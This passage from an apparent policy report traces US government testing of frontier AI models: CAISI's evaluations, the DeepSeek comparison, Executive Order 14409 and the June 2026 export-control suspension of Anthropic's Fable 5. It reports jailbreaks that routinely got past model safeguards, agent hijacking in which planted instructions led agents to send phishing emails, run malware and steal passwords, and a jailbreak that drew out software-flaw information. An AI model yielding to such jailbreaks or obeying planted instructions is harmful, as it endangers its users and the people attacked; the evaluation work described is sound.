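| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are small. In the American hacking test, Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best older model solved 14. The result for o1 was clearer, because it solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three more, all in cryptography.

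Scores from the two reports are not comparable. In the American machine-learning test, 0% meant no improvement to the model being worked on, and 100% meant the largest improvement humans had made to it. Sonnet averaged 57% in its own evaluation. When it later served as one of the comparison models for o1, none of those models averaged more than 49%. The likely reason is that staff had tuned the software around the model for Sonnet in the first evaluation and for o1 in the second. If so, a government tester's choice of software can change a score by about as much as a new generation of models does, which would matter if an official threshold depended on the score.

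For biology, the American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every category except reading tables from scientific papers. When the staff gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Specialists from the NIH and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests of o1. The British institute, also a civilian body, ran biology tests but did not publish its findings.

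The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. The US institute tried publicly known jailbreaks, most of which worked. The UK institute also wrote its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic was free to release the model anyway, and it did. Both institutes warned that such safeguards are only one of a developer's protections, and that the result alone could not show how risky the model was.

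### 2025: a new name and new tasks

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (note in CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). This ended the order's reporting requirement, the only part of the system that was mandatory for developers. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on January 31, required three White House advisers to review every action taken under the revoked order. It also called for a national AI action plan.

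The AI Safety Institute was an obvious target for this review, since Biden had created it to carry out the revoked order. It survived, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center remained the industry's main contact in government. According to NIST, its mission includes developing and running evaluations with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

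That last task is odd for a testing laboratory, because a body that argues abroad against regulating American models has a reason to find their risks small. People outside the government expected the center to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, but it kept testing models.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI a new subject, foreign AI. CAISI was to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations, compare American systems with those of adversaries, track how widely people used foreign models, and look for security flaws and foreign influence in them. By May 2026, when CAISI signed up three more developers, it had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the plan and Lutnick's instructions.

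The plan stated the president's policy, so it placed no duty on developers. The lack of a duty made little difference for Chinese models, because CAISI could download many of them without needing anyone's permission.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first big evaluation under the plan on September 30, 2025. It covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had drawn wide attention in January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

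The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

The differences in security were much larger. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, and DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran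 malware and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

Lutnick, the secretary in charge of CAISI, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." But MeriTalk reported that CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged limitations in its methods and wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model."

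The sharpest criticism came from Eric Hartford, a developer who makes open models with the usual refusals removed. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He complained that it blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded weights on one's own computer, which sends nothing. He also objected that CAISI had used secret benchmarks, had left out other open models such as Meta's Llama, and had looked for Chinese bias but not for American bias.

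Some of these criticisms are fair. Counting only Chinese propaganda is a political choice, even if the count is accurate, and outsiders cannot repeat a test they are not allowed to see. Other complaints are weaker. The comparison was not only with closed systems, because one of the American models, gpt-oss, has downloadable weights. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The jailbreak and hijacking results therefore apply to people who run the model at home. Hartford may well be right that the safeguards are weak because DeepSeek spent less on safety training, but a company that builds a product on the model has the same problem whatever the cause.

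CAISI does not seem to have answered Hartford directly. It went on to evaluate other Chinese models, starting in November 2025 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* rates it as the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In the wider debate about restricting Chinese AI, Just Security, a law and policy journal, cited CAISI's findings as evidence of consistently weak safeguards, but accepted that running open weights on American hardware protects users from some of the risks.

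CAISI tested DeepSeek again in May 2026, this time its V4 model. It chose its benchmarks in advance and found that V4 cost less to use than similar models, which suggests that it was willing to publish results favorable to a Chinese company. It also used secret tests again. NIST reports that V4 scored 74% on a well-known public test of software engineering and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. V4 may have seen the public problems, or ones like them, during training, which is a reason to use secret tests. But the small American model GPT-5.4 mini fell slightly further than V4, from 73% to 41%, so PortBench may simply be harder for weaker models. Outside researchers would need to see PortBench's questions to find out which explanation is right.

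## April to June 2026: Mythos, the split in the administration and Executive Order 14409

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that led to a dispute over whether CAISI should remain the government's main tester. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not plan to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

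One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, the system on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

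Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were supposed to fix their systems before other developers built a similar model, but they had little time. On May 5, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos. Early testing became much more urgent, because an agency that first heard of such a model on the day of its release would have no time to fix its own computers beforehand.

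On April 19 Axios reported, from two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos. This was awkward because the Defense Department, which the NSA belongs to, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Axios could not establish what the NSA was using Mythos for, though most other organizations with access were scanning their own systems for flaws. In May, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) cited several unnamed people who said the NSA was testing the model. The two reports may well describe the same work, since using a hacking model and testing one both involve having it try to break into a system.

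Meanwhile the White House was controlling access to Mythos without a published procedure. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies, on national security grounds. The White House did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI widened access to GPT-5.5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response to Mythos, which may explain why the Treasury later got a leading role in the executive order.

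### Competing plans and CAISI's new agreements

Reporters learned most of what happened next from anonymous sources, who may have had a side in the argument. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) relayed a May 4 *New York Times* report that the White House was discussing an executive order on government oversight of models before their release. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. Trump signed roughly that a month later.

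The same day, Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a separate plan in the National Cyber Director's office for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios cited two anonymous sources, one of whom said the work began before Mythos came out, which would mean officials had other reasons for wanting to give the military a testing role.

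Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job of CAISI director after four days. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's science office during Trump's first term, took over, according to MeriTalk.

On May 5, a day after the *Times* story, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could now test models from five leading American developers before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. It described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, a role that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given it. Commerce's rivals could easily read this as a claim to lead the testing of frontier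 models, whether or not Commerce intended one.

On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further than any of these plans. He told Fox News that the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove their models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug." The Food and Drug Administration can keep an unapproved drug off the market, so the comparison implied that the government could block a model's release.

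Within hours Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers." Mitchell (2026), in *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux*, took this as a sign that an approval system was unlikely. Her unnamed sources described several competing drafts. Some officials wanted to make pre-release review a condition of government contracts, and CAISI was still a candidate to conduct the reviews.

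### The deleted announcement and the "knife fight"

CAISI took down its announcement on Friday, May 8. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the link led to an error message the following Monday and later redirected to CAISI's site.

The explanations for the removal all come from unnamed people, and they differ. Uren noted that the *Washington Post* attributed it to "sensitivity" from the White House. Gold later reported that the White House had asked for the removal because the announcement would conflict with the planned executive order. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that CAISI's staff had to take the page down without learning why. These accounts could all be true if the White House gave managers a reason and they did not tell their staff. The agreements survived, but the deletion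 was an early sign of the White House's control over what CAISI could publish, which tightened later in the year.

On May 11, the *Post* published its "knife fight" story by Zakrzewski and colleagues. They reported that the National Cyber Director's office wanted a large center for evaluating models inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials objected that CAISI already had a working evaluation system and staff with advanced degrees. The reporters relied on two anonymous people for their account of the proposal and on others for the wider debate. MEXC's *White House 'knife fight' as Trump commerce officials battle national security aides* (2026), a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's site, quotes the story at length.

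The argument was also about how strict testing should be. One of the *Post*'s sources said some people in the intelligence agencies and elsewhere thought testing "needs to be mandatory." Commerce had been promoting the industry, so moving the tests to the intelligence agencies could mean closer scrutiny. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official and one of the few people to speak on the record, said the administration was "re-litigating everything on AI policy right now."

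On May 12, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools, but he wanted Commerce to have a role as well. The NSA can have early access without being in charge, so Congress or the president could have given each side part of what it wanted.

### The opponents of vetting

A third faction disliked any government review of models. Its best-known member was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March but still attended briefings. According to a Politico story that Kahn cites, Sacks feared that voluntary review would work like a licensing system and slow down releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Tech Policy Press reported that he remained worried even after officials rewrote the draft to rule out mandatory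 licensing.

Some of Trump's supporters also wanted stricter rules than those in the draft. Steve Bannon, his former adviser, and more than 60 others signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. A poll of Republican voters found that 79% favored government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute, which worries that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, commissioned the poll, so it is weaker evidence than an independent poll. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary system.

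White House officials began describing the order to companies on the evening of Tuesday, May 19, according to four unnamed people cited in *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026). On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026).

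Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the order because the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

Accounts of who changed Trump's mind are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that Sacks, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had all spoken to him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cited other anonymous sources who said that several chief executives could not attend the signing. Trump's own words fit the lobbying account better than the scheduling one.

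Sacks had reportedly said at a briefing earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. Musk's part is also odd, since xAI had signed its agreement with CAISI only 16 days before. If he did lobby against the order, he may have been content with a private arrangement with Commerce but opposed to a formal system involving the NSA and other agencies. Nobody has published what he told Trump.

Industry also had more practical complaints. One source asked Axios why the Treasury would lead efforts to find and fix software flaws, which CISA and NIST usually do. The source also asked whether a developer that lent a model to the US government for up to 90 days could still share it with allied countries for their own safety tests. A limit on sharing could have affected Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested American models jointly with CAISI.

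Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that a 90-day review is a real burden in a fast-moving industry, but thought it was justified. Without the order, they argued, the government would keep getting access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case. The White House's treatment of Mythos supports their point, since Anthropic had no published rules to consult when officials objected to its plans.

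### Section 3 of the signed order

On June 2, Trump signed a revised version in private. Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending the government's own computers. Section 3 contains the testing provisions and gives the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to do the following work.

| Task | Who must do it | Whom they must consult |
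|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
| Determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA's director and, as appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
| Design a voluntary framework for access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |

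The three agencies in the middle column must consult the others, but they can go ahead even if NIST objects. The order does not name CAISI.

It is also unclear which of the three agencies is in charge. Ropes & Gray describes a group led by the NSA. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark and the Treasury as the lead for the framework. The order doesn't fully support either description, because it names the three agencies together and has no procedure for settling disagreements among them. It assigns only one decision to a single person, the NSA director.

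**Clause (a)** covers the benchmark and that decision. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet them. Ropes & Gray also points out that the public will not get the usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

The clause covers only "advanced cyber capabilities," so a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreement with the developer.

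Under **clause (b)**, the framework would let developers ask the government whether a model under development is covered, lend the government a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners. The government would have to protect the model and the developer's trade secrets.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public's, although news reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Because the clause specifies "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer the government two days and still meet its terms.

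The choice of partners could matter a great deal commercially, because a company with early access can repair its systems before its competitors. After reading the May draft, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that it would let officials pick winners and losers, which Wiles had said the administration would not do.

**Clause (c)** bars mandatory licensing, so the NSA cannot cite section 3 to demand that a developer get permission before a release. Sacks praised the order for this, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The draft that Trump had refused to sign contained an identical clause, so the clause cannot be what made the new version acceptable.

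The bar applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, such as Commerce's export controls. It also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model longer than promised.

### How a model would go through the process

Suppose a developer finishes a model called Kestrel in September 2026, after the agencies have built their benchmark. On September 14, the developer asks the government whether Kestrel is covered. The real threshold is secret, so imagine the NSA's director has set it at completing five of ten simulated attacks on computer networks. Kestrel completes six, and on September 28 officials tell the developer that the model is covered, but they may not be able to say which attacks it completed.

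The developer plans to give Kestrel to its trusted partners on Wednesday, November 4. It gives the government access on Monday, October 5, to allow the full 30 days. In October, the two sides agree on a list of partners. The developer suggests four banks and a power company, and officials ask it to add a supplier of hospital software.

On October 20, government testers discover that Kestrel can take over a program that many hospitals use. They tell the developer and ask it to wait until the program's maker has fixed the flaw. The developer can agree or go ahead on November 4, and nothing in section 3 lets the government stop it. Suppose it goes ahead and then releases Kestrel to the public on December 2, a date the order has no rule about.

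The developer could also have stayed out of the process from the start. Officials would then have had no early access under the framework, though they could have examined Kestrel after its public release.

NIST may have commented on the benchmark over the summer, but section 3 gives it no task in Kestrel's case. CAISI could test the model's knowledge of biology separately and send the results to the developer. Section 3 does not require CAISI and the NSA to compare their findings, so the developer might be the only one to see both. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalized the framework in August without releasing it, so the real process may have more steps.

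### What changed between May and June

Gizmodo published the full text of the May draft in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The draft is nearly identical to the signed order. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences, both in section 3.

The larger change is to the access period, which fell from 90 days to 30. If Kestrel's developer had handed over the model on October 5 and allowed the full 90 days, its partners would have waited until January 3 instead of November 4. Some industry officials had asked for 14 days, which would have ended on October 19.

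The shorter period also reduces the number of models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month span in which developers released six models. If all six had been covered, the government would have had about six models in review at any time under a 90-day period and about two under a 30-day period. That is a big difference for an office the size of CAISI, but the shorter reviews would be more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities.

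The other difference is in Commerce's role. The draft required the three agencies to consult the director of NIST, which is part of Commerce, but did not mention the secretary of commerce. The signed order requires them to consult the secretary "through" NIST's director, which gives Lutnick a formal role and probably more control over what NIST says. Commerce gains only a little, because it still only gives advice.

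The Next Web reported that the draft would have given CAISI a formal mandate and imposed reporting requirements on developers. The text that Gizmodo published does not mention CAISI or impose such requirements, so The Next Web may have been describing an earlier version.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter period a minor win for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight, because Trump signed "practically the same document." Neither version includes the National Cyber Director's plan for a center under the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA did best in the dispute, because its director kept all the powers in the draft, including the power to determine the threshold.

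### NSPM-11 and the gaps in the order

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum that ended the 2024 division of testing work among the agencies. Its 15 addressees include the head of the government's personnel office but not the secretary of commerce.

The memorandum is mainly about how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI, which makes the omission of Commerce less of a snub. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

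It also affects testing. The NSA's AI Security Center, the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence must work with companies on securing advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that this work could include joint testing and research. Developers would then have a regular channel to the NSA that does not go through CAISI. The NSA would also have to help bring these models into use quickly while its director decided which were dangerous enough to need special handling.

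In its July analysis of the executive order, the Congressional Research Service identified several gaps. The order leaves the definition of a covered frontier model to the classified process, provides no new money, and does not make clear which organizations should do the technical work, such as developing the benchmark, or what resources they would need. CAISI has experienced testers but no assigned part in the benchmark beyond NIST's advice, so the agencies could end up building a second team to do similar work.

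The voluntary approach also has weaknesses. The government could miss a dangerous model if its developer declined to take part, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly, or if the review was too short. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. Collecting those details in government systems could also attract hackers, a serious risk for a program meant to improve cybersecurity.

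The signed order's most important omission is that it does not specify what should happen if a test shows that a model is too dangerous to release. Mitchell had reported on May 20, citing unnamed sources, that the draft would put off this question.

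## June 2026: Commerce uses export controls to take Anthropic's models offline

Ten days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his administration decided that a model already on sale was too dangerous. It used export controls, which the order had not changed, to force the model off the market.

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected members of Project Glasswing, the early-access program that had begun with Mythos Preview in April. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had filters that blocked most hacking requests, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters so that security teams could use it to look for flaws.

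The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had worked with US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers to attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. It says nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had approved the release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials had heard about it several times and had not objected. The Axios account fits better with an order that gives officials no power of approval.

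### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get Fable 5 to provide information about software flaws that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces how the finding reached the cabinet. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not only Anthropic's. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

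Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Amodei maintained that the jailbreak was too narrow to justify a withdrawal. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

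Senior officials made the decision, and they disagreed about who should be involved. Amodei had calls that day with Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to a Politico account cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

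Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials were angry that Anthropic had given Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond the 111 they had approved. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* took the *Post*'s report to mean that Amazon's finding was only the last straw, but noted that the story relied on anonymous sources and that Amazon's founder owns the newspaper.

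### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS, Commerce's export-control agency, can restrict a product by writing a public rule, but sending an "is informed" letter is much faster. In the letter, BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license to export a particular product, effective immediately. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS has used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and sent some to Nvidia as recently as 2025.

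Commerce can also send an "is informed" letter without approval from State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licenses. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that this one had gone through no interagency review.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, although the license requirement applied to citizens of every foreign country. The letter also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national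 security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power.

Inside the United States, the ban depended on the concept of a "deemed export". If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in Ohio, this can legally count as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not treated as foreign nationals.

It is doubtful that using Fable 5 is an export. A user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce could reply that a foreign company might copy the model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers (distillation). The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds this unconvincing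 because engineers can also work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the framework plausible on its face because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build hacking tools, might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover remote access. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

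### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

Although the letter did not order it to, Anthropic also cut off Americans, because the ban took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the ban also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's own staff.

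Many people also reach a model through other companies' software. A firm in Chicago, for example, might have 40 programmers, including two foreign nationals without permanent residence. All 40 would use a coding tool that sends their requests to Fable 5 through the firm's single account. Anthropic could see the account but not who typed each request. To obey the letter that evening, it would have had to block all 40 programmers or trust the firm to exclude the two foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that similar problems would arise wherever companies had built the models into internal tools or automated agents.

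### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

Officials gave several reasons for the ban. Sacks emphasized the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

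These reasons require different kinds of evidence. CAISI could test a jailbreak, but finding out who had used Mythos would need an investigation, and testing Fable 5 could not show whether the government's networks were ready.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic argued that a general standard of withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases.

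Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. But Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

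### The NSA loses access

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in the shutdown, according to two anonymous sources cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One of them said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

The agency had been using Mythos to test the security of internal networks. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that the model broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told an *Economist* journalist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorized exercise to find weaknesses. The official added that the teams had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Project Glasswing.

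If officials wanted to keep the model locked down until the government had improved its own defenses, this was a bad result, because the ban took a tool away from people testing those defenses. It also suggests that nobody had worked out in advance how the ban would affect the government's own users.

### The models return

Commerce lifted the ban in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to named organizations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. About 100 organizations got the model back, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

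The version with fewer safeguards came back first, possibly because Anthropic could check whether a customer was on a list of organizations but not the nationality of every Fable 5 user. Lutnick wrote that Commerce had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong people and that he had found the safeguards adequate. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. According to GovConWire, Commerce did not explain how it had chosen the organizations.

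Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter to catch the behavior in Amazon's report. The company said the filter blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards before the controls ended. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic had the most to gain from a favorable summary, and it did not attribute the 99% figure to CAISI. If the summary is accurate, Commerce's own testers also thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when Lutnick imposed the ban. That would weaken the case for such a broad response, but it would not prove that Amazon's warning was wrong, because safeguards can be strong overall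 and still have a gap.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It would:

- give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers;
- report serious jailbreaks quickly and share the fixes for testing;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research; and
- work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

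The first promise was to "designated government partners", so it did not settle whether CAISI or the NSA would do the testing. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to score jailbreaks. Officials had no agreed scale on June 12. Under the companies' draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find.

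### The request to OpenAI

During the same weeks, the administration restricted an OpenAI model without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. A source said they intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The NSA's director had until August to set the threshold required by Trump's order, so officials were using Mythos, another company's model, as a rough substitute.

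OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said more mildly that these were partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". OpenAI cooperated but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

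CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model publicly on July 9, less than two weeks after the preview began. OpenAI had a much easier time than Anthropic, partly because officials acted before the public release, so OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model that customers were already using.

When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". But a week earlier, Lutnick had announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's order. A developer who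 heard this may find it hard to treat the government's next request as optional.

### Who made the technical judgments

| Decision | Who assessed the risk | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June 9: release of Fable 5 | Anthropic, with US, British and private testers | Anthropic |
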